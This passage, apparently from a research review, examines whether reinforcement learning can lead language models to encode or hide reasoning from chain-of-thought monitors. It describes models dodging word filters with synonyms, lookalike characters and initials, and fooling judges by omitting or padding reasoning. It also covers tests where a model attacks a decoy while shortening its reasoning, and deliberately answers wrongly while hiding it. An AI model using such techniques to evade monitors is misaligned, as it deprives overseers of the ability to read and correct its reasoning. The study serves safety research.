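Reinforcement learning is also harder with vectors. Ordinary policy-gradient methods need the probability of each choice, and a plain continuous state doesn't provide one. *SLPO* (2026) described reinforcement learning from final rewards alone as unexplored for the simplest vector-based models. *LaDi-RL* (2026) points out that a wrong answer may come from a poor vector or from a poor reading of a good one, so it averages the rewards of several readings of the same vectors. This is the same problem of writer and reader, though averaging makes it easier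 to judge the writer.

*Latent-GRPO* (2026) points out that when several different vectors lead to correct answers, reinforcing all of them can produce an average that doesn't. For example, a model could encode heads as 1 and tails as −1, or the reverse. Either code works, but averaging them gives 0 for both sides and puts the model back on the saddle. Choosing one word at a time avoids this problem because it commits the model to one option.

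Some reinforcement learning with continuous reasoning works. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) trained models with up to eight billion parameters to reason in mixtures of ordinary tokens, without having them copy written solutions. These models matched models trained on discrete words with one attempt per problem and did better with 32. But the best results came from using continuous tokens in training and ordinary words afterwards, so the gains did not depend on a private continuous code. Training also started with tokens the models could already use.

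Continuous reasoning would therefore make it easier to strengthen a convention that already had a weak effect, but these experiments give little reason to expect one to form from nothing. A code would also be less necessary in such a model, because people can't read its vectors directly. Even so, when Hao and colleagues translated Coconut's first vector back into words, it often corresponded to an intermediate result in the calculation, as a written step would.

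## What happens when reinforcement learning penalises the plain words?

In April 2025, *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?* reported the first results from the coin task and from a similar experiment in arithmetic. Skaf and colleagues later combined these with a third task, about characters in stories. In all three, a filter lowered the reward when certain words appeared in the chain of thought, and nobody told the model to use a code. Baker and colleagues had already found that penalising a model for thoughts about cheating can remove the thoughts while the cheating continues. It remained unclear whether the model was still writing those thoughts in code, since it may not have needed to write them down.

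### From one synonym to the next

In the arithmetic task, a model with three billion parameters multiplied two numbers and lost reward for writing an asterisk as the multiplication sign. It switched to the word "times". When the researchers banned that and a few other obvious alternatives, it used a typesetting command that prints a multiplication dot. They then asked a chatbot for synonyms and banned about 70 of them. The model then used a character that looks almost identical to the asterisk but that a computer treats as different.

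All three replacements already meant multiplication, so the model could read each one the first time it wrote it. In the one-bit model, this is the case where both habits start near full strength. The three runs took roughly 60, 80 and 110 minutes to settle. The longer lists seem to have slowed the search a little, but they didn't push it towards an arbitrary mark.

This is good evidence about what training finds first, but weak evidence that a model can hide its working. The filter ignored the digits, which contain most of the information in a multiplication. Skaf and colleagues used only the coin task to check whether the model needed the substitutes. In multiplication, a model that left a blank between the two numbers might have done just as well.

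### What the coin runs found

The coin task was more useful for studying codes because the model rarely found a ready-made synonym. In more than one run it wrote S for heads and D for tails. In other runs it used P and D, R and L, or characters that look like H and T but have different character codes, the same trick as with the asterisk. In many runs it never found a way round the filter.

The researchers ran their final set-up three times for six hours each, changing only the random seed. In one run, the model learned to answer correctly without the forbidden strings. With one success in three, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 1 to 91 per cent, so the result is nearly useless as an estimate of that rate. The difference between the runs is more informative. All three had the same model, task and reward, and the successful run shows that the model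 could use a code and was rewarded for doing so. The other two runs probably failed because the model did not happen to find one.

Successful runs often stayed on a plateau before the penalty dropped sharply. The researchers took this to mean that the model learned fast once it came across a working code. The pattern is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because steady growth in the one-bit model also produces it.

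The effect was clearer when the prompt gave the model a code, by naming a pair of everyday words to use for the two sides. The model then learned quickly and reliably. The reward had not changed, so the earlier failures can't have come from a lack of incentive to use a finished code. But the prompt supplied both the words and their meanings, so it solved the problems of writing and reading the code together.

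The most direct test did not change the prompt. The researchers mixed prepared correct traces, written in the code, into the training batches, up to a tenth of the total. The model learned sooner as the share rose, although the results don't establish that the speed was strictly proportional to it. The prepared traces changed only how often a batch contained a working example. If the model had been unable to use the code, or if the code had not been worth using, extra examples should have made little difference.

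Even this test doesn't separate learning to write the letters from learning to read them. Suppose a ready-made trace contains L for tails, then a flip to the other side, then R for heads. Making that trace more likely teaches the model both to write R and to treat the earlier L as tails. The test shows that the model lacked working examples, but not which of the two habits it was missing. Teaching it only to read the letters before reinforcement learning began would help to show which.

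### Why one changed letter may not help

The researchers were surprised that the reward sometimes stayed flat after the traces had shrunk to bare lists such as "Flip 1: H, Flip 2: T", even though the model seemed to need only to change a single H to any other letter to earn more.

But the change earns more only if the model can still read the letter. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, each forbidden letter costs 0.05, and the model reads the new letter correctly with probability $q$. Misreading one state reverses every later state, including the answer. The expected gain from changing one letter is then

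$$0.05 - (1-q)$$

which is positive only if $q$ is above 0.95. Changing every letter at once doesn't make the problem go away. In a trace of six flips it would save 0.30, but the model would still have to read each letter correctly about 93 per cent of the time to come out ahead. These penalties are illustrative, but they show why a plateau is less surprising than it first appears. A letter that looks like an easy improvement to someone who knows what it should mean can be a loss for a model that doesn't.

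Training may find the encoding more easily by replacing one letter at a time. If the model replaces H but keeps T, it can infer by elimination that the unfamiliar letter means heads. The new letter could then become established before T disappears. Records of which letter disappeared first in the successful runs would show whether training took this route.

### Did the model rely on the letters?

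The researchers used their forced-opening test to check whether a successful model relied on the text of its reasoning. The model used R for heads, L for tails and S, apparently, for the same side as before. The researchers measured accuracy on 320 samples for each opening.

| Forced opening of the working | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| "Flip 1:" with no letter | 98% |
| "Flip 1: R" | 56% |
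| "Flip 1: L" | 55% |
| "Flip 1: S" | 50% |

We would expect accuracy to drop to about 50 per cent if the model relies on its notes. The forced letter is right about half the time, and the model should nearly always reach the correct answer when the letter is right and the opposite answer when it is wrong. The researchers read some of the traces and found that the model did seem to continue as if the letter were true.

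The accuracies for R and L also give a rough idea of how often this happened. Whenever R is right, L is wrong, so the two accuracies would add up to about 100 per cent if the model always believed the letter. They add up to 111 per cent, so the model may have ignored the letter, or recovered from it, in roughly a tenth of cases.

This shows that the model used the text, but not that it needed it. A model that could track the coin silently might still follow its written working when the two conflicted. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* reports later coin experiments in which models with encoded reasoning had to answer immediately, either with or without their earlier working. The working raised their accuracy by 50 to 52 percentage points, so without it they did no better than chance. Those models did need more than a single step of silent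 computation, but the comparison doesn't rule out that a row of meaningless marks would have given them enough extra computation to do the sum.

### Did the letters already mean something?

Skaf and colleagues think the arithmetic substitutes depended on existing meanings but the coin codes did not. If they are right, training built a convention out of arbitrary symbols in the successful coin runs, which should be hard according to the chicken-and-egg argument.

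The case for this is weaker than the contrast suggests. The researchers read S as "same" in the run with the forced openings, which supports the commenter's suggestion that S and D were short for "same" and "different". S and D also turned up repeatedly, which is suspicious. The 24 letters besides H and T give 552 ways to choose one for heads and a different one for tails, so two runs choosing evenly among these pairs would agree only one time in 552. Models don't choose letters evenly, so a shared preference for S and D could have another source, but the wording of the task is the obvious candidate.

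The two readings differ when the coin starts on tails and stays on the same side at the first flip. A model that uses D for tails will write D, whereas one that uses S for "same" will write S. This matters because if S means "same", the list of S's and D's only copies the prompt. It doesn't record which side the coin is on, so the model would still have to work that out silently by counting the D's.

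R and L are better candidates for a new convention. They may have come from "right" and "left", since the prompt mentions the sides of a coin. But nothing about right and left makes R mean heads rather than tails. Even if the model already treated the letters as a pair, training would still have had to settle which letter meant which and get the model to read them the same way it wrote them. This puts R and L somewhere between "obverse" and Q, and they're probably the strongest evidence in these experiments that reward alone can establish a partly arbitrary code.

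They also involve only one bit. *artkpv s shortform* lists, among related experiments, a failed attempt to get an eight-billion-parameter model to develop three-bit messages through reinforcement learning. A three-bit code has to distinguish eight messages, and most of Barrett's simulated signalling games also failed at that number. A language model differs from Barrett's urns in many ways, so the similarity is only suggestive. Still, it would be rash to assume that a method that sometimes finds a one-bit code will also find longer ones.

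### How much of the path did the researchers build?

The researchers had to stage the coin training carefully to get any successes. They began with no penalty, so the model could learn the task in plain words. They then penalised the full words, which left the initials available, and later penalised the initials too. The penalty per string was slightly smaller in the last stage than in the first penalised stage, to discourage the model from going back to full words if it got stuck.

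Each stage made the next one easier to explore. A model that writes "the coin is now showing heads" is unlikely to put an isolated R at the end. Once its reasoning is a list of flips with one letter after each, switching to a different letter is a much smaller change. The order also mattered because, when the researchers penalised the initials too early, the model tended to shorten its reasoning towards nothing, which avoided the penalty but ruined its answers. They added a penalty for very short responses to prevent this.

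The researchers also rewarded the model for keeping some randomness in its word choice. In early failed runs it had become almost deterministic, because one fixed way of writing the answer was enough for such a narrow task. If a model always writes the same trace, reinforcement learning has no alternatives to select from. They did not test each measure separately, so we don't know which ones were necessary.

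The experiments therefore show that training can find a code when someone has removed several of the obstacles, but not how often it would find one without that help. Developers could provide some of the help by accident. A developer who starts with a short list of forbidden phrases and extends it whenever the model finds a way round it is also introducing the penalty in stages.

The experiments were small, which limits what both their successes and their failures show. The coin model had only three billion parameters, and a few quick trials with a seven-billion-parameter model gave similar results. Large training runs use far more samples and would come across rare traces more often, so the failures are a poorer guide to large runs than the successes. The researchers also suggest that a future model that understood its own training might explore codes deliberately, in which case the odds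 of writing one by accident would matter much less.

The filters were very simple as well. Hiding the same reasoning in innocent-looking text is much harder to learn, as Schulz and colleagues found.

### Names that carried no penalty

In their third task, Skaf and colleagues gave a seven-billion-parameter model short stories and asked what the characters knew or believed. A question might ask where Julia thinks Joshua will look for a letter opener after somebody moves it. The filter penalised the names of certain characters in the chain of thought. The researchers used other names only for testing. They repeated the training with ten random seeds.

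The model wrote fewer names as training went on, including names that were never penalised. Substitutes for both penalised and unpenalised names appeared almost as soon as the penalty began. The model shortened Addison to Addy, reduced names to initials, changed their capitalisation, ran them into neighbouring words and replaced them with general nouns. Its answers got worse when the names had nearly disappeared, then recovered as the substitutes spread. It eventually went back to using some names openly, apparently because the gain in accuracy outweighed the penalty.

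The early dip resembles the strong-penalty case in the one-bit model, except that this model had plenty of usable replacements close at hand.

"Write the initial" is a single rule, and a model that learns it from Julia can apply it to Peyton without any further reward. It would therefore be misleading to count every disguised name as a separate discovery. The model doesn't need to practise reading the initials either, because the story is in the prompt and it can look up whose name begins with P. Training had to find a habit that the model already understood, and the same weights then applied that habit to every name. But the substitutes on the test stories followed several patterns. Training may have found a handful of rules, or the model may mainly have learned to avoid names and improvised the substitutes.

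An accident in the early runs supports the idea that training picked up habits close to what the model already did. The prompt asked for the final answer in lower case, and the model began to write the characters' names in lower case too, which happened to get past the filter. Later in the same kind of run, it moved on to initials. The formatting instruction had determined which workaround the model tried first, and Skaf and colleagues removed it from later prompts because they wanted to study codes that came only from the reward.

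Some of the substitutes didn't work as names. In one trace, the letter j stands for both Julia and Joshua, so the initial alone can't tell them apart. The model sometimes called a character "Raz", which had no obvious connection with the story, and a name like that wouldn't identify anyone if the model used it for every character. In other traces, it used strings of nonsense syllables, or treated a name in the question as a typo and answered about somebody else. Some of this looks more like damage from training than a code.

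The forced-opening test covered only the coin task. The researchers have since said that the model's reasoning can depend on some of the filler names, but the overall recovery in accuracy doesn't show which names were responsible. A good test would be to swap two characters' filler names halfway through a trace and check whether the answer changes to match.

Skaf and colleagues worry that a model penalised for something trivial, such as swearing, could learn to disguise its reasoning about more serious matters. Their experiment shows a much narrower generalisation, with disguises spreading from some names to others, and they acknowledge that they can't predict how far such spreading would go. Still, the result weakens one version of the exploration argument, because training doesn't have to find a new substitute for every forbidden word if the words belong to a class that one familiar trick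 can cover.

### Codes that the prompt supplied

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* used reinforcement learning on the coin task to make coded traces for testing its measure of steganography. The prompt specified the codewords, so these runs show which parts of a code reinforcement learning preserves, but not how a model might discover one.

The basic reward was enough to train a model with one codeword for each side of the coin. Another model had two codewords for each side but kept using only one of them until the researchers added a bonus for variety. The bonus sometimes led the model to stop reasoning and write only codewords, so they added a penalty for writing too many.

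The second word for heads was easy to find, since it was in the prompt, but it added nothing to the answer. If one word is slightly more common than the other, the reward does not correct the imbalance, and the rarer word can disappear by chance. A code that is richer than the task requires therefore needs some other source of reward. A monitor could provide one by learning to recognise the first word.

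The same paper reports a more telling failure, from repeating the loan task with a smaller model of seven billion parameters. Gemini 1.5 Flash had learned, without instruction, to convey an applicant's nationality through the tone of a summary, but the smaller model did not find this strategy by itself. The researchers first had to train it for 1,000 updates with a reward for using a positive tone for Welsh applicants and a negative tone for English ones. Another 2,000 updates on the loan task brought it to about 90 per cent accuracy, compared with 70 per cent for a model that used the applicants' finances correctly.

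The smaller model could use tone as a signal once it had been taught to. The researchers thought it had failed to find the signal itself because it was less capable than Gemini. This seems plausible, although the two models' training also differed in other ways. If the researchers are right, failures with small models may depend partly on which subtle variations those models happen to produce.

### Training against a judge

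A word filter leaves so many gaps that it can't show what a model would do against a more capable monitor. In a five-day project on a training course in 2025, a small team tried to make a four-billion-parameter model solve school maths problems in a way that misled a judge, which was another copy of the same model. The reward was

$$R = P_{\text{model}}(\text{correct})\,[1 - P_{\text{judge}}(\text{correct})]$$

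so it was highest when the model was sure of the right answer and the judge, after reading the model's reasoning, was not.

Training made no progress. The model tended to repeat its answer, eight times in one example, and the judge then assigned full confidence to that answer. Nearly every attempt earned a reward of almost exactly zero, so there were almost no differences in reward for reinforcement learning to use.

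The reward also made a code harder to find. At the start the model and the judge were identical, so if both saw the question and the reasoning, they gave the correct answer the same probability $p$, and the reward was $p(1-p)$. This is about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$ and rises to 0.25 as $p$ falls to 0.5. The easiest way to increase the reward was therefore to write reasoning that left both the model and the judge unsure of the answer. A good code would have brought the reward close to 1, but only after the model had learned to read something that the judge could not.

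The team then tried an easier version that penalised the model for stating the correct answer in its reasoning. The model sometimes left the answer implicit, as they had hoped, but it also spelled the number out in words and moved its working outside the section that the penalty covered. Later it stopped writing any reasoning. It got fewer problems right, but the judge had nothing to read and was wrong every time.

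The team was new to reinforcement learning and had only a few days, so its failure is poor evidence about what longer training could find. The shortcuts are more informative, because the model could take each one without learning to read anything new.

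## Do reasoning traces drift towards private language without a penalty?

In the coin and story tasks, a penalty pushed the model away from plain words. Ordinary training for correct answers doesn't necessarily include such a penalty, but a model's language may drift away from English anyway. If small changes accumulated, the model could develop a private code without jumping directly from "heads" to Q.

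Suppose a model tracking the coin first writes "The coin is now showing tails". It learns to shorten this to "coin now tails". It has read plenty of German, where the word for the tails side is *Zahl*, so it sometimes writes "coin now Zahl". Later it gets into the habit of writing an odd word, such as "vantage", before the name of the current side. Eventually "vantage" might mean tails by itself, because of associations that only this model has. At each stage the model can already read nearly everything it writes, and it gets better at reading the rest with practice.

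Roger's chicken-and-egg argument applies mainly to the later stages, because the early ones require almost no new decoding skill. Drift might therefore be fast at first and stall around the point where it would start to hide anything. If so, seeing the early stages in real models is weak evidence about whether training can reach the last one.

### What the reward favours

Developers often penalise long reasoning, which rewards a model for compressing its language. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each token subtracts 0.0001. Dropping 200 unnecessary tokens then adds 0.02, so it raises the total reward unless accuracy falls by more than two percentage points. A model can probably drop that many instances of "the" and "so" with little loss of accuracy. Replacing a four-token phrase with a new one-token symbol, ten times in a trace, removes only 30 tokens and adds 0.003. The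 total reward then falls if misreading the symbol lowers accuracy by more than 0.3 percentage points. The numbers are only illustrative, but the example shows why pressure for brevity favours shorthand that the model can already read.

Training can also change how often a model uses words that have no effect on the answer. Under the basic policy-gradient rule, every token in a successful trace gets the same credit. If the model happens to write "disclaim" in a few successful traces, the update makes "disclaim" more likely, even if the word didn't contribute to the answer. These accidental changes should roughly cancel out over many batches, but when they don't, an answer-only reward does nothing to restore the old wording, so meaningless words can remain in the traces.

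Strange text can therefore have several explanations. "Coin now tails" is compression. If "vantage" gradually changes meaning, that is drift, though a reader may still work out the new meaning from context. If the model writes "vantage" regardless of the coin, the word is residue. The word is part of a working code only if the model uses it to reach the answer and a reader without the key can't tell what it stands for.

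### Mixed languages

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a useful case because DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on worked examples of reasoning. Its traces sometimes mixed languages, repeated themselves or became hard to read. DeepSeek added fine-tuning on readable reasoning for the later model R1 and discouraged mixed languages. Roger thought people had made too much of the mixing, because a multilingual person can follow a change of language and he found that R1-Zero's traces were usually in plain English.

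In GPT-5.3-Codex, a later OpenAI model, Apollo Research found that 0.55 per cent of reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016 per cent for GPT-5, a 34-fold increase. Apollo Research is an organisation that tests models for deception. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Unintelligibility Is Ours* quoted the figures from the model's system card, the safety report that OpenAI published with it.

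The foreign words often made sense as replacements for English ones, so a reader with a dictionary could probably follow them. They were more common when the reasoning had broken down into repetitive loops. The increase in foreign words is consistent with the early part of the proposed route, but it doesn't show that the model gave words private meanings.

### The vocabulary of o3

Better evidence of changing meanings comes from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines part of o3's reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training. Early on, the model rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Later it used them more often, and more often to mean whatever might be overseeing or scoring it from outside the scenario it had been given.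 The researchers had to read many traces by hand to notice this, because the words look ordinary.

This is the clearest sign that reinforcement learning can shift what a model's words mean without anyone trying to hide their meaning. But "watchers" is an obvious metaphor for overseers, and one sceptic in the debate remarked that the shift was small, less new language than bored children could invent in five minutes.

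The model also used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety research organisation, beyond its normal meaning. Across five tests of its behaviour, it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", usually in connection with deception, evaluation or alignment. In one test the name appeared about 0.35 times per thousand reasoning tokens. A name used this loosely could mislead a reader, but it would be a poor symbol for a precise calculation.

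The finished version of o3 wrote much stranger text, such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Commenters on *The Unintelligibility Is Ours* cited an earlier study in which o3 used "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as ordinary web text does. Schulz and colleagues used "disclaim" and "overshadow" as coin symbols, but they told the model what each one stood for. In o3's own traces, much of this vocabulary looks more like residue than symbols with a meaning. In one trace, the model wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times. The repetition may have given it extra forward passes for silent computation, but the repeated words added no new information.

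A commenter who had worked on the o3 study said that nearly all of this repetition appeared after safety training, when OpenAI fine-tuned the chain of thought directly. Before that stage, o3's language had drifted but contained far less repetition. If this is right, the most famous examples of o3's strange language did not come from rewarding outcomes alone.

The same commenter argued that we should expect reinforcement learning to cause shifts in meaning unless developers take steps to prevent them. An opponent replied that many other models write something much closer to normal English, including some that are more capable than o3 or probably had more reinforcement learning. On this view, o3's language depended on details of its starting point and training setup.

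This is hard to settle by looking at finished models, because other developers may have rewarded readable reasoning, sometimes by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that, for some recent OpenAI models, the language models that scored attempts had access to the chain of thought. Anthropic had made the same mistake with several of its models. Readable traces from such models are therefore weak evidence that rewarding only outcomes doesn't change the language of the reasoning. But the opponent also reasonably asked what evidence could count against the drift theory if its supporters can attribute every readable model to some unseen countermeasure.

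Drift could also build up from one model to the next. Commenters suspected that OpenAI had used o3's reasoning as training text for later models. That would explain why some GPT-5 models shared o3's odd words without each discovering them separately. It would also weaken Roger's argument about later stages. Training on an older model's traces is supervised learning, which can teach a new model to write and read an existing usage at the same time. Reinforcement learning would then only have to add a little drift in each generation. Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed this, and developers could filter out unreadable traces before reusing them.

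### Are the unreadable parts load-bearing?

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, by a researcher who posts as Jozdien, seemed to provide much broader evidence of unreadable reasoning. Of the 14 models tested, R1, R1-Zero and another open model called QwQ often mixed nonsense phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent answers. Claude models were easier to read. When Jozdien cut off the reasoning where it became illegible, accuracy fell by 53 per cent, which suggested that the illegible parts helped the models answer correctly.

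Cutting off a trace at an odd word, though, also removes any readable reasoning after it. Suppose a model writes "48 + 27 is 75, marinade marinade, 75 + 16 is 91". If we cut the trace at the first "marinade", the model loses the second sum and may well get the answer wrong. The test would then make the odd word look important even though it did nothing. A better test would remove or replace only the odd words.

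A more basic problem with the data was that Jozdien had used R1 through an outside hosting company, and a badly configured host can make a model produce random words. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the experiment with the same code and 100 difficult science questions, but a different host. GPT-4o again scored each trace, giving higher scores to less legible text. The average score fell from 4.3 to 2.3. No trace scored above 5, whereas 29 per cent had scored above 7 in the original paper.

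The model also answered better on the second host. Its share of wrong answers fell from 40 to 29 per cent overall, and from 78 to 48 per cent on questions where the original traces had been especially illegible. The strange text looks much more like damage from the hosting than an efficient private language, because we would not expect the model to do better without such a language.

Jozdien found this convincing and accepted that the paper did not properly support some of its claims. He still thought illegible reasoning might help a model more than no reasoning, even if readable reasoning would help it most. He had sampled 100 answers to each of 100 questions and found very little overall correlation between legibility and accuracy. One participant in the wider debate pointed to a result in which paraphrasing the illegible sections sometimes restored performance. In those cases the exact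 words probably weren't essential, and the paraphrasing model must have recovered at least some of their meaning.

The re-run covered only R1, so it doesn't explain the other models' results. But it removes the best-known example outside OpenAI of a model that appeared to depend on text people couldn't read.

### Rewarding unreadable reasoning directly

If drift could easily lead to a useful private language, a reward for unreadable reasoning should speed up that drift. Roger tested this in *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* (October 2025) by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school competition maths, with rewards for correct answers and for reasoning that did not look like maths or English. The reasoning did not have to pass as innocent text, and the prompt told the model that it could be weird.

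Claude 3.5 Haiku rated each trace from 0 for clear mathematical reasoning to 1 for completely unreadable text. In Roger's examples, ordinary algebra scored 0, a similar solution with its vowels removed scored 0.41, and random characters scored 1. Each training update used 16 attempts at each of 64 problems. The longest runs lasted about 4,000 updates, or roughly four million attempts and a billion tokens.

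None of the four main runs produced reasoning that was both unreadable and useful. In one, the model fooled the rater by writing a long stretch of gibberish and then solving the problem in plain text. Roger switched to a stricter rater that scored only the lines most like ordinary maths. The model then wrote nearly the same useless filler for every problem, even after ten times as much training as it had needed to fool the first rater. A third run also got stuck producing gibberish.

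In the fourth run, the model kept writing its maths in the ordinary way, then repeated the last line until it reached the length limit, which partly fooled the weaker rater.

Accuracy in the gibberish runs rose slightly over time. Roger attributed most of this gain to the model getting better at answering without reasoning, partly because it had seen the same problems many times. Accuracy never came close to that of even a short run with readable reasoning.

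These failures support the view that exploration is hard, but the rewards may have made a gradual path harder to follow. With illegibility $i$ and correctness $c$, the reward for a properly formatted answer in the first two runs was

$$0.5 + i(1+c)$$

With Roger's example ratings, a correct solution without vowels would earn $0.5 + 0.41 \times 2 = 1.32$, while completely unreadable text with a wrong answer would earn 1.5. The reward therefore did little to lead the model through abbreviated but useful reasoning. Both runs also started from an early stage of the third run, which gave no reward for a rating of 0.5 or less, so dropping vowels, rated 0.41, would have earned nothing there.

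The fourth run gave a better incentive because its reward was $(0.5+i)c$. A correct answer earned 0.5 with plain reasoning and 0.91 without vowels. But a first step such as leaving out a single vowel would probably not have changed the rating, because the weaker rater gave three whole-number scores from 1 to 5, so the rating could change only in steps of one twelfth. Repeating the final line was easier to discover and did not require the model to read anything new.

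Roger warned against drawing strong conclusions from a small model and a limited set of runs, and one commenter thought the model was between ten and a thousand times too small. A useful follow-up would fine-tune the same model to write its solutions without vowels, then remove those examples and apply the same reward. If the model kept the abbreviated style and its writing became even harder to read, the main obstacle in the original runs was probably finding the first step.

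### Roger's forecast and GPT-6 Astra

In 2025, Roger estimated a 70 per cent chance that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Pro would understand the topics of at least 99 per cent of reasoning traces from regular transformers trained in 2025 and 2026. He excluded models that developers had deliberately trained or prompted to be harder to understand.

Understanding the topic is a fairly low standard, since a monitor could meet it and still miss a plan for sabotage. When a commenter raised this, Roger said he chose to measure topic understanding because it was simpler, and that his main worry was schemes too complex for a single forward pass. The commenter expected that by 2026 some models would carry out plans that GPT-4o could not predict from their reasoning, without needing a new language, which is compatible with Roger's prediction.

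The latest evidence mostly favours Roger's forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes an assessment by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute found that Astra's reasoning was more compressed than that of GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and contained more unclear phrases. It could still generally understand the reasoning, and expected context to explain some of the unclear phrases. However, it tested only single exchanges, and had preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning might become less legible in the later turns of longer tasks.

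This doesn't settle the forecast, because the institute did not measure how often GPT-4o and the other two models could identify the topic, and models trained in the rest of 2026 will also count. For each model, a random sample of about 300 traces with no failures would give reasonable confidence that the failure rate was below 1 per cent. The sample would need to include traces from long tasks, where drift seems most likely to cause trouble.

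Astra may not be a regular transformer. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes its use of looped transformers, which run some of their layers repeatedly and so can do more computation per token without writing it out. The safety experts Fortune interviewed worried mainly that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until models' reasoning became completely opaque.

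Astra is also harder to monitor than its predecessor, but this does not show that it uses a code. A model can keep its plans out of the chain of thought by computing them silently or by choosing not to write them down. The UK institute found that Astra could do both better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Without written reasoning, Astra could solve about half of the maths competition problems that take people around 31 minutes, while Sol could solve about half of those that take people about 4 minutes. Astra may have seen some of the problems before, however. It also followed instructions about what its reasoning should contain in 93 per cent of samples, compared with 48 per cent for Sol.

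OpenAI's own tests support the same conclusion. The company instructed Astra to attack a decoy system and told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Even without instructions to evade the monitor, Astra wrote much less reasoning, and none in some successful attacks. The monitor missed more attacks because it had less to read.

In another test, OpenAI told Astra to get multiple-choice questions wrong on purpose and hide that it was doing so. A monitor that could read only the reasoning caught less than 11 per cent of Astra's cases, but nearly all of Sol's. A model doesn't need a code for this, since it can give a wrong answer without explaining why. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported no evidence of steganographic reasoning in Astra, and suggested that the risk of evasion might largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

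## Can training find reasoning hidden inside innocent text?

Nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a released model. Schulz and colleagues suggest that current training may do little to reward hidden reasoning, that models may lack enough control over their chains of thought, or that the skill may be hard to learn. They tested the last possibility by instructing or training models to hide a computation inside an ordinary answer, and compared the results with those for encoded reasoning and steganographic messaging.

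The researchers switched off the models' chains of thought and had them do the hidden work in the answer itself, because a failure in the chain of thought might only have shown that a model has little control over what it writes there. Each test combined an ordinary question, a hidden computation and a rule for recording every intermediate result in the answer, for instance in the formatting of its words. The model gave the hidden result on a final line. GPT-5-mini read the answer without that line and rated from 1 to 10 how out of place its contents seemed. The researchers counted answers rated 3 or lower as covert. This standard is fairly lenient because GPT-5-mini was not given the rules, and a monitor that had them could have decoded the formatting directly.

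### Why a shell game is harder than a coin

One hidden computation was a running sum where only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number matters. The coin task is the simplest version, and a model can solve it silently by counting the flips.

In the shell game, the order of the moves matters. Five cups sit at positions 0 to 4. One move shifts every cup by one place, and the other swaps the cups at 0 and 1 and those at 3 and 4. If the ball starts at 0, a shift followed by a swap takes it to 1 and then back to 0. A swap followed by a shift takes it to 1 and then to 2, so counting the moves of each kind isn't enough to locate the ball.

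Some puzzles in which order matters still break down into a few rounds of counting, which a transformer can do in parallel. These two moves generate $A_5$, the smallest group of rearrangements that doesn't break down this way. A long shell game should therefore force a model to write down where the ball is.

### Instructions without training

Schulz and colleagues first gave eight leading models instructions, two worked examples and ten steps to record. Several could send hidden messages. With one scheme, Gemini 3.5 Flash recorded 87 per cent of the given values correctly, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing, and its average suspicion rating was only 1.2.

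When the models had to work out the values of the shell game themselves, they were essentially never both covert and accurate. They recorded the first few positions of the ball correctly and then did no better than chance. The researchers think the models computed these first positions silently and copied them into the text, which would be hidden messaging rather than hidden reasoning. No model answered more accurately with hidden working than when it answered immediately. GPT-5.5 benefited from encoded reasoning after seeing a few examples, but even five examples did not help it reason steganographically.

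Karpov found a similar gap. He tested five Anthropic and OpenAI models on arithmetic, equations and mazes that they could usually solve with open reasoning but not by answering directly. The models had to hide their working in an acrostic. By his strict standard for hidden reasoning, which also required them to evade a monitor, no model succeeded on more than 11 per cent of any kind of problem, and most scores were zero. Claude Opus 4.6 failed to solve 128 problems covertly that it solved with a row of full stops in place of hidden working, and there were no problems that it solved only covertly. Yet Claude Opus 4.5 could hide a known sequence of eight single digits without a mistake.

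One earlier result seemed to conflict with this. In *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs*, Zolkowski and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.5 track a direction through 3 to 12 moves while hiding its working in unrelated text. Its accuracy was about 75.5 per cent with either of two hiding schemes and 72.1 per cent without them.

OpenAI has since retired GPT-4.5, so Schulz and colleagues repeated the test with seven models of similar ability. They noticed that the instructions for hiding also explained the task more fully than the comparison prompt did. Adding this explanation to the comparison prompt, with no request to hide anything, raised accuracy by 3.6 to 8.3 percentage points in six of the seven models. Compared with this expanded prompt, one hiding scheme helped no model and the other helped two, by between four and five points.

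Those two gains held up in a larger test, but the models' texts did not contain the hidden working. When the researchers decoded the texts, they recovered the right direction less often than a coin toss would. One model averaged about four and a half sentences that could carry information, whether it had 3 directions to record or 12. The researchers suspect that trying to hide something in each sentence made the models go through the moves one at a time, though they did not test this. So the gain seems real in some models, but it isn't evidence that they reasoned through a code.

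### Stuck after two steps

For the main reinforcement-learning runs, Schulz and colleagues used a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters and a coin-style task with five steps. The prompt explained the code and gave a worked example. The reward for steganographic reasoning and messaging was

$$R = 0.1f + a\left(1-\frac{s-1}{10}\right)$$

where $a$ is the share of the five values that the model recorded correctly, $s$ is the suspicion rating and $f$ is 1 for a properly formatted answer. An answer with all five values right earned 1.1 if GPT-5-mini rated it 1, and only 0.2 if it rated it 10.

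The model learned both encoded reasoning and messaging within about a hundred updates. In the steganographic reasoning run, it still recorded only 69 per cent of the values correctly at the last evaluation, after 760 updates. Its suspicion rating had fallen from 6.2 to 1, so it had learned to write innocent-looking text but not to reason within it. The penalty for suspicion doesn't explain why the model learned messaging but not steganographic reasoning, because the same penalty applied to both.

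The model recorded the first value perfectly and was near chance from the third onwards. If it always got the first two right and guessed the other three, its average would be

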